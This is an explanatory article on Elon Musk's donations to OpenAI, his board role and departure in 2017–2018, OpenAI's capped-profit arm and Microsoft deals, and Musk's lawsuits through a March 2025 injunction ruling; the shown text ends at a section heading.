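# Elon Musk and OpenAI: his donations, his board role and his lawsuit over its mission

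## Why Musk funded OpenAI and what was promised, 2015–2016

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. Elon Musk co-founded it, co-chaired its board and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He said he gave the money out of concern for AI safety. He left the board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to him. The founders put little of what they promised one another at the start into legally binding documents.

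In 2015 Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Sam Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in very young startups. Both took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Both also disliked Google, the company most likely to build AGI first. Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab openly trying to build AGI, in 2014.

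Musk's private emails are the best evidence of his motive because he wrote them long before the lawsuit. In February 2016 he told a colleague that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that month, which OpenAI (2024) published in a post about the dispute, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. That April, he told a journalist that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. He testified similarly at trial ten years later, saying that he wanted AI to be safe and did not want companies like Google to control it alone, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In the emails, he wrote more about who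 would own AGI than about whether anyone could control it. He also wrote repeatedly about wanting to beat DeepMind, and it is hard to separate that motive from his concern about who would own AGI.

### The founding emails

The founders' correspondence came out through Musk's lawsuit and two posts OpenAI published in 2024. It starts on 25 May 2015, when Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that, if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that the technology belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", and that the people building it receive startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

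Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. Seven to ten researchers would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a salary plus YC shares, so that their financial gains would not depend on what they built. Altman also proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", so openness was a matter of judgment from the first detailed plan onwards. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

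By 20 November, Altman was proposing a Delaware nonprofit with three named board members instead of five: himself, Musk and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever. The board would elect two outsiders as additional members. He also made the most concrete safety commitment in the correspondence. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule.

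Musk's reply did not mention the safety rule. He wanted the lab to be independent of YC, and he thought that paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He added, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. OpenAI later made this suggestion the first exhibit in its case that Musk had wanted a for-profit. The exchange shows that the nonprofit form was Altman's idea and that Musk had doubts about it. But his objection was about pay, he made it before the organisation existed, and he then funded the nonprofit. His doubts in November do not rule out that he was relying on the nonprofit structure by January.

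On 8 December Musk and Altman traded drafts of an opening statement for the launch. Musk's described a nonprofit research company that would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any obligation to generate financial returns. It would spread AI technology as broadly as possible so that power was "not overly concentrated". Altman kept the first sentence and tightened the rest. Musk said "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", which is relevant to whether the statement should be read as a contract.

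### What reached paper

OpenAI's lawyers filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware that same day. A nonprofit corporation has no owners and must use its assets for the charitable purpose stated in its founding papers. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the certificate. OpenAI's stated purpose is to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to" AI. The public is to benefit from the results, and OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Its property is irrevocably dedicated to those purposes, and if it dissolves, any remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government.

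These are real legal limits, but they are looser than the language in the emails. The certificate does not mention AGI, safety or keeping power dispersed, and it does not forbid the charity from owning a business. Because it is qualified by "seek to" and "when applicable", the open-source clause requires little. The clause was also later amended. In a motion asking the judge to rule for it without a trial, OpenAI (2025) set out the April 2020 text, which says only that the corporation will "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit.

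OpenAI (2015) posted its launch announcement on 11 December. The announcement has warmer language and no legal provisions, but it keeps the drafted mission almost word for word. It said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", and the lab would share its patents, "if any", with the world. The firmest public statement on openness came nine months later, when OpenAI applied for tax exemption. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes the application as saying that regularly sharing research with the public "is central to the mission of OpenAI". OpenAI also told the tax authority that it would release software under open-source licences while keeping ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

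OpenAI did not adopt the safety bylaw in its founding bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016. The eleven-page document has no clause on releasing dangerous technology, and OpenAI filed the same bylaws with California in August 2017. The board had general authority over the corporation, so it could have blocked a release, but no rule required the staff to bring a release to the board.

The bylaws also show that Musk had little formal power. Each director had one vote. The directors were also the corporation's only members, and a majority of members could elect directors or remove them without cause. Members also voted on any sale of substantially all the assets and on any change to the certificate. The bylaws do not provide for a chair (the president was to preside at board meetings), so the title "co-chair" carried no powers of its own. A director who resigned lost membership and all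 these votes immediately.

### What "open" meant

On 2 January 2016, two days before the bylaws took effect, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The message linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the former technology chief of the payments firm Stripe, who was to run OpenAI's engineering. The founders then had a short exchange about the organisation's name.

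Sutskever's answer addressed the essay's main scenario, a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself too fast for anyone to respond. He argued that if this happened, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help unscrupulous people with the most hardware. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the lab neared its goal. He took the name OpenAI to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

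OpenAI (2024), answering Musk's first lawsuit, cited this as proof that he understood the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The email is good evidence for that narrow point, and a second exchange supports it. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk draft answers for a *Wired* article that said giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later, when a technology could be dangerous. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

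Neither exchange fully supports OpenAI's case, though. Sutskever justified secrecy on safety grounds, and nobody in these emails asked Musk to accept it for commercial advantage. Brockman's draft instead promised that OpenAI would in all cases be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research", and said it wanted those benefits to go to the world rather than to any one institution. OpenAI's post also omits the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". In the full email, Sutskever treats openness partly as a way to hire people, which is less flattering to the lab and to Musk, who had just agreed with him.

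### The money

Brockman and Altman first planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015 Musk told them that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He wrote that they should announce a $1 billion commitment and that "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". OpenAI's launch announcement gave that figure as the joint commitment of nine funders, including Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. Bloomberg describes the $1 billion as Musk's own pledge, which does not match the announcement.

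FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* has the most reliable account of what Musk then paid. It is the text of a January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the payments as undisputed fact. The order gives the total, the rent and the amount paid after Musk left the board; the other two amounts below are calculated from these by subtraction.

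| Period | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2017 | Gifts of $5 million a quarter | about $25 million |
| September 2016 to February 2018 | Office rent | about $3 million |
| February 2018 to 14 September 2020 | Office rent, after leaving the board | just under $10 million |
| Total | | about $38 million |

The quarterly gifts thus came to about five payments. They ended in 2017, when Musk and others were fighting over the lab's structure and he threatened to stop funding it. The rent payments continued for three more years. According to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*, he ended them because he no longer trusted Altman after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model.

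Larger totals still circulate. Musk claimed $100 million in a 2023 post on X, and his 2024 complaint alleged more than $44 million. OpenAI wrote "less than $45M", which is compatible with $38 million. Fortune (2025) reported his lawyer's figure of about $45 million for the years up to 2018, but that cannot be right as dated, because Musk had paid only about $28 million when he left the board. Neither side has publicly itemised the remaining gap of six or seven million dollars. Musk also bought Teslas for four OpenAI employees, but these would not account for it. The early totals were most likely estimates. Under oath, Musk gave the lower figure: "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

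OpenAI, citing its tax filings, puts all donations from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, which makes Musk's share roughly 29%. He gave under 4% of the $1 billion announced, and all the donors together gave about 13%. Taken literally, his offer to cover any shortfall would have cost him more than $860 million. But OpenAI could hardly have enforced the offer, because he made it in an email about what funding figure to announce, with no payment schedule or signature. Musk faces the same difficulty, since most of what he says OpenAI promised him was similarly informal.

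### The terms of the gifts

A charity may normally spend a donation on anything within its stated purposes. If the donor and charity agree on a narrower use, the donation is a restricted gift and the charity must keep to that use. Donors and charities usually record such restrictions in a gift agreement, but Musk had none with OpenAI. In early 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had put in tens of millions without a written contract. According to Fortune, his lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust".

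Musk gave the money through intermediaries, which made his case harder. At first he used YC's charitable arm, YC.org, which acted as fiscal sponsor, an established charity that collects donations for a project awaiting its own tax exemption. After OpenAI received its exemption in November 2016, he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor deducts the gift from taxable income immediately and may recommend where the money goes, but the charity legally owns it and can decline the advice. Musk's agreements with all three intermediaries described his contributions as unconditional and irrevocable. OpenAI's motion also mentions his private foundation, the Musk Foundation, but redactions in the public version hide what it paid. In practice the intermediaries forwarded the money every time, and no party has pointed to an exception.

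OpenAI's documents also suggest that Musk's donations were unrestricted. Its bylaws reserve "complete control and discretion" over contributions unless the board resolves otherwise. OpenAI argued that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and that Musk had access to the filings and never objected.

Musk testified that he had attached two conditions to his donations, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would stay a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found "some factual support" in the early emails for conditions of some kind and held that the point was genuinely disputed, which left open whether the gifts had created a trust that he could enforce. Neither of Musk's conditions concerns safety. The only safety rule the founders had discussed was the bylaw, and Musk does not claim to have made his donations conditional on it.

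Open Philanthropy, another funder worried about AI risk, got its terms in writing. It announced a grant of $30 million over three years, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant was for "general support", so like Musk's payments it came without limits on spending, but the published terms tied it to a board seat and a defined job. Musk held his seat as a founder, and no document linked it to his payments.

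## The dispute over control and Musk's departure, 2017–2018

In the summer of 2017 the founders concluded that donations could not pay for AGI, and they spent about six weeks trying to design a company that could. The talks failed over how much control Musk would have.

### The cost of computing

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that he estimated the smallest computer cluster that could keep an AI lab competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. Large clusters had previously let labs run many experiments at once, which he thought mattered little, but researchers had now learned to use hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, for a single experiment. Musk replied that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

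Sutskever estimated OpenAI's hardware needs a month later, in an email that OpenAI published in December 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He also wanted exclusive access to new chips, especially those from Cerebras, a startup the founders were considering merging with OpenAI.

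Donations could have covered the first year's hardware, which would have cost slightly less than the $20 million a year that Musk was then giving, although OpenAI also had salaries to pay. But the $10 billion was about 75 times what all of OpenAI's donors gave from 2016 to 2020. So the case for a for-profit rested on Sutskever's forecast. He thought that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, a single overnight experiment might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI".

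Musk accepted the argument. After meeting him on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit was definitely the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018, building both AI and hardware, and later a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

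### Terms for a new company

Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his go-between with OpenAI, spoke to Brockman and Sutskever over the last weekend of August. Her memo to Musk, sent just after midnight on 28 August and reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, listed seven open questions, mostly about ordinary matters such as equity and how many hours Musk would work. The two founders would let him have more control if he put in more time, but not if he put in less. Zilis thought they would be satisfied if he had near-full control and worked five to ten hours a week.

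The only condition of theirs that seemed non-negotiable to her was "an ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, which meant a guarantee that power would be spread more widely after the first two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later, "This is very annoying," and told her to encourage them to go and start a company. He wrote, "I've had enough," but kept negotiating for three weeks.

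The founders also met Musk in person that month. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk stood up and stormed around the table, angry that they would not agree to his terms on control and equity. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Brockman is a defendant and was recalling a meeting almost nine years earlier, and Musk's emails from September are much friendlier.

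Musk wanted a majority of the equity, according to a text message of 4 September between Zilis and Brockman that describes him as "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" per cent. OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis and the email compilation attributes it to Brockman, but either way it is a second-hand report. According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he did not care about equity personally and needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He also told the others that he would have to be chief executive.

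### The board arithmetic

Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever early on 13 September. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats, elected by the ordinary shareholders. Investors in the first round, in which Musk would hold a large majority, could appoint four more directors. He did not expect to fill those seats immediately, but he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 and probably 16 as new investors and independent directors joined. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove any of these later directors.

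| Directors on the board | Musk's appointees | Musk's share of votes | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

Musk would have chosen four of the seven directors, so adding one he hadn't chosen would have ended his majority. But any two directors could have blocked a new appointment, so his control would have lasted until he agreed to give it up. The founders could have used the same rule to stop him from adding more allies, but he would still have had a majority of four to three.

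Musk had a reasonable case that he would have let the board grow. He could hardly raise billions of dollars without outside investors, and he expected each lead investor to want a seat. He called 25% his "min comfort level", and wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose". In his experience, boards of sensible people almost never split over a single vote. This does not read like a plan for permanent control by one person. Still, Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a guarantee in August, and Musk's email offered only a prediction, with no date or event at which he would have to give up his majority.

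In the 4 September messages, Zilis and Brockman discussed what power Musk's shares would carry and when the company might move to a "traditional board". Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so with 50–60% of the voting shares Musk could have picked most of them. Expanding the board to 16 would not have protected the others if the company had later adopted that system.

Musk assumed they would reach a deal and went ahead. On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation for him called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. This is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose that its directors must weigh. According to notes of a call that month, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to something that was an "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp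 or C-corp or something" ("B-corp" was the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation). The old nonprofit "should still exist in some form".

Musk's lawyers later quoted only the words about philanthropy, as evidence that he had insisted on keeping OpenAI charitable. In her January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers likewise wrote that he had insisted throughout that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". The full notes do not support that reading well, since he was proposing a for-profit in the same sentence.

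### The exchange of 20 September

At 2:08 p.m., Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman a letter on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that the two of them had been about to finally commit the day before when they realised they had kept quiet about serious concerns for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They wanted to work with Musk so much that they were happy to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable". But they objected that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he claimed to hate the job.

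They wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. They shared this fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, saying that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI.

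They also criticized Altman and themselves. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, whose stated reasons had changed, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that thinking about the money they might make in two or three years had kept them from pressing the issue of control. They asked all four founders to meet that day.

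Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay", he said, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". He also said discussions were over. At 3:08 he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

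Altman's full reply was "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", which Musk later treated as a promise. OpenAI's 2024 post gives 2:17 PM as the time of all three replies, but the court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* dates Altman's to 9:17 the next morning, which would have given him a night to think before sending it.

The founders correctly warned that the terms of 13 September gave Musk a way to keep control for as long as he liked. We can't know whether he would have used it, but Altman's testimony makes the worry easier to understand. He recalled Musk saying of his control, "maybe I should pass it to my children", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The founders said they could create some other structure without this danger, but their letter is weaker for not describing one.

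Musk's reply later became important evidence for his side because it links his money to OpenAI's nonprofit form. However, he wrote it five days after Birchall registered a for-profit for him. He demanded that Brockman and Sutskever commit to staying, but did not ask them to promise that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm.

### The assurances and Brockman's journal

The threat worked quickly. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee not to leave for something else. She said Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". Almost everyone at OpenAI had heard by then that the for-profit was not happening. Zilis also passed on Altman's report that "Holden", presumably Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million,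 but there was no firm commitment.

According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that committing to the nonprofit now also meant giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for some period and signing a non-solicitation agreement, which would restrict them from recruiting OpenAI's staff elsewhere. They never agreed to these terms. OpenAI says Zilis also told them that Musk might still consider a for-profit with them, but not for another six to nine months.

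Brockman kept a private journal during the dispute, which Musk's lawyers obtained in the lawsuit. In September he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The most damaging entries date from 6 November. After breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp" and that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He wrote that the "true answer" was that they wanted Musk out, and that if they converted, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". After a meeting with Musk, he added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without him. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

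Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff as saying there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances". In her order, reproduced by FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers wrote more cautiously that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. She was deciding only whether the fraud claim could go to trial, and at that stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion.

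OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context, and published longer extracts. It said Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's October terms, and thought it would be deceptive to accept them and convert later. The line after the one about a lie supports this. In it, Brockman drafted what they should tell Musk instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". The entry ends with a ranked list of options: a public benefit corporation with suitable control, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something new. OpenAI also says that Musk and his staff knew which option Brockman and Sutskever preferred.

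In context, the first passage reads more like Brockman talking himself out of a false promise than planning to make one, which helps OpenAI. The context helps less with the second passage, where he predicted that Musk would have a fair complaint if they converted. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Musk already knew their preference. According to Brockman's notes of the November meeting, they told Musk that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". That was true, but it left out what he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast. The journal is good evidence that Brockman was less committed to the nonprofit than he let Musk believe. It is weaker evidence of a settled plan to convert, because he was still torn between several options. It also provides little evidence about Altman, who according to the same notes wanted Musk to stay on the board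 and "not go to war".

### Tesla, and the exit

OpenAI says that by November Musk wanted to merge it into Tesla instead, and called the collapse of the for-profit a happy accident because the for-profit could never have raised enough money. Brockman's notes record Musk complaining that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions" and that the other people named on the website had not paid. Brockman thought OpenAI might need up to $150 million for 2018, more than its donors gave in total from 2016 to 2020. He and the others told Musk that they would eventually have to raise $10 billion, which Musk thought impossible for a nonprofit.

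They spent the winter looking for money and considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says the offering would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, and that Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018. On 21 January, Altman told Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it.

On 31 January Musk rejected the ICO, saying it would make OpenAI lose its credibility. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only ways forward he could think of were to greatly expand OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. He said his involvement would "drop to near zero" unless they fixed things. Brockman replied that night that their "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". He added that they also had to put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't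 matter who wins if everyone dies".

This email is Musk's best example of an assurance given after the journal entries. But Brockman wrote only that they would try. He also told Musk that the people they were approaching had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", and that Altman was working on a fundraising structure that did not rely on a public offering. Musk therefore had reason to suspect that a for-profit was still possible.

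Within hours Musk chose Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI, had emailed him that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete with Google on its current funding. Karpathy thought a for-profit might attract investors who would push it in the wrong directions. He preferred that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI would speed up Tesla's self-driving software, and the extra car sales would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman at 3:52 a.m., calling Karpathy "exactly right". Gonzalez Rogers's order attributes the "cash cow" proposal to Musk, but the phrase was Karpathy's. The founders had already objected in September to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla has a duty to maximise returns to its shareholders. That objection applied more strongly to moving the whole lab there. The plan also conflicts with Musk's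 later claim that he donated on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit.

The others refused, and on 20 February Musk said goodbye to the staff. But on 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a one-line resignation backdated to 20 February. In its 2025 court motion, OpenAI gave the effective date of his resignation as 21 February.

The public explanation for Musk's departure at the time was a potential conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), a Chinese article, repeats a version of this explanation, in which Tesla and OpenAI were competing for AI researchers. The article also recounts testimony by Joshua Achiam, then a junior researcher, that he told Musk at the farewell meeting that his plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded unsafe and reckless, and that Musk called him a jackass.

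Brockman gave a different explanation at trial. He said equity had mattered, but the founders could not resolve the problem of Musk's desire for control, because no single person should control AGI. The founders also doubted that Musk had the patience to run the company. Brockman testified that Musk had called an early forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" in front of its developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). The Republic gives a third account, in which Musk suspected Altman and Brockman of plotting to turn the lab into a profit-seeking company and cut ties despite Altman's reassurances.

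The emails fit Brockman's account best, although they also show that Musk sincerely thought OpenAI would fail. The conflict with Tesla was real, but it existed largely because Musk had decided to pursue AGI there after failing to get control of OpenAI. Suspicion probably played some part, since he testified that he began to think in 2017 that he was being "swindled". But it cannot fully explain his departure, because OpenAI says he told the staff as he left to pursue the path they saw to raising billions, and he kept paying the office rent.

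Musk's money gave him an effective veto in September 2017, when OpenAI had no comparable donor and dropped its for-profit plan within two days of his threat to withhold funding. But it did not get him the majority stake, the chief executive's job, the extra board seats or the merger with Tesla. He also lost most of his leverage by stopping his quarterly gifts. By November, Brockman was writing that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

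His board seat mattered less, since it was apparently one of five. OpenAI says the other members privately considered removing him that November but decided it would be wrong. The seat did give him a vote on major asset sales and a right to know what the board was doing. He gave up both about a year before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm.

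## OpenAI's for-profit arm and Musk's lawsuits, 2019 to early 2026

Musk first sued OpenAI in 2024, after Microsoft had invested $13 billion in its for-profit arm. Much of the litigation was about whether a former donor had the right to sue over this.

### The capped-profit arm and Microsoft's investments

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a fixed cap, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond it. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its countersuit that the partnership had to pursue the nonprofit's mission. It also wrote that the board had wanted a structure that could attract the $10 billion the founders thought AGI would cost.

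Gonzalez Rogers put the cap at "north of $250 billion" in her January 2026 order, reproduced by FindLaw. The nonprofit would receive no residual profits until investors and employees had reached that cap. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit, which the nonprofit still controlled.

Musk knew some of this. Altman sent him a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and he replied to neither. On the day of the launch, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. OpenAI says it had offered him equity and he had declined. But the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap was or that the nonprofit had transferred its assets.

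Microsoft was the main outside investor. Its agreements limited what it could get back:

| Date | Investment | Microsoft's maximum return | Multiple of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | not given in the order | |

The $60 billion limit was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded, it would double in about four years, so it was a fairly weak limit for a patient investor.

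The 2019 deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. It gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. The two later deals widened Microsoft's rights. In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had anticipated the complaint. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project to bring researchers together so that the researchers could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

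### The state suit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024. He said that when he funded OpenAI, he had secured an agreement to keep it a nonprofit developing technology for the public's benefit (Beaty and O'Brien, 2024). He also argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and that OpenAI had broken this "Founding Agreement" by privatising the model for Microsoft's benefit (Fortune, 2024).

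A plaintiff suing for breach of contract must show that a contract existed, that he kept his side of it, that the defendant broke it and that this harmed him. Musk had trouble showing that a contract existed because nobody had signed a founding agreement. According to OpenAI, he assembled one from the certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange with Altman and a blog post. Of the three, only the certificate was a formal legal document.

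OpenAI published some of its emails with Musk in March to show that he had supported a for-profit and wanted to control it. In court it called the suit "frivolous" and filed a demurrer, arguing that the case failed even if everything Musk alleged was true. On 11 June, the day before the judge was due to hear the demurrer, Musk's lawyers told OpenAI that he was withdrawing the suit. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) reports that they gave no reason and withdrew without prejudice, which left him free to sue again. The timing suggests that they expected to lose, though they may have preferred another court.

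### The federal suit and the attempt to stop the restructuring

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court in Northern California and with new lawyers. He again alleged a founding agreement and added fraud, racketeering and other claims. Calderón Gómez, a law professor, told Fortune (2024) that the case had some merit because courts might disapprove of OpenAI giving up its nonprofit structure.

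In November Musk expanded the complaint to 26 claims and 107 pages. He added Zilis and xAI, the AI company he had founded in March 2023, as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant. He attached many of the founders' emails as exhibits, and OpenAI published a longer selection in December. Each side tried to show that the other had wanted a for-profit, and both had evidence.

By then OpenAI was planning to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would give up control in return for shares, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI said it needed ordinary shares to compete for investors and staff. Some recent investors had insisted on the right to withhold their money, or take it back with interest, if the restructuring did not happen.

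On 29 November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the change until trial. Courts rarely grant these. The applicant must show that he will probably win, that without the order he will suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours him and that the order would serve the public.

Gonzalez Rogers refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025, but her reasons were encouraging for Musk's central claim, that his donations had created a charitable trust. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she called that question a "toss-up". The emails were "highly suggestive", but he had no contract or gift document. There was also evidence, some of it in an exhibit to his own complaint, that he had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself. If there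 was a trust, she wrote, fairness and the public interest would favour an injunction. She agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and offered a trial that autumn.

His other requests were much less successful. xAI accused OpenAI and Microsoft of telling investors not to fund competitors, but its evidence was three news articles, and it had raised more than $11 billion itself. Musk also objected to two people with ties to both Microsoft and OpenAI's board, but both had left the board before he raised the issue in court.

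Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took the ruling to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that the judge needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). His reading seems right, although the headline's "wins big" is too strong for a toss-up.

### The bid and the countersuit

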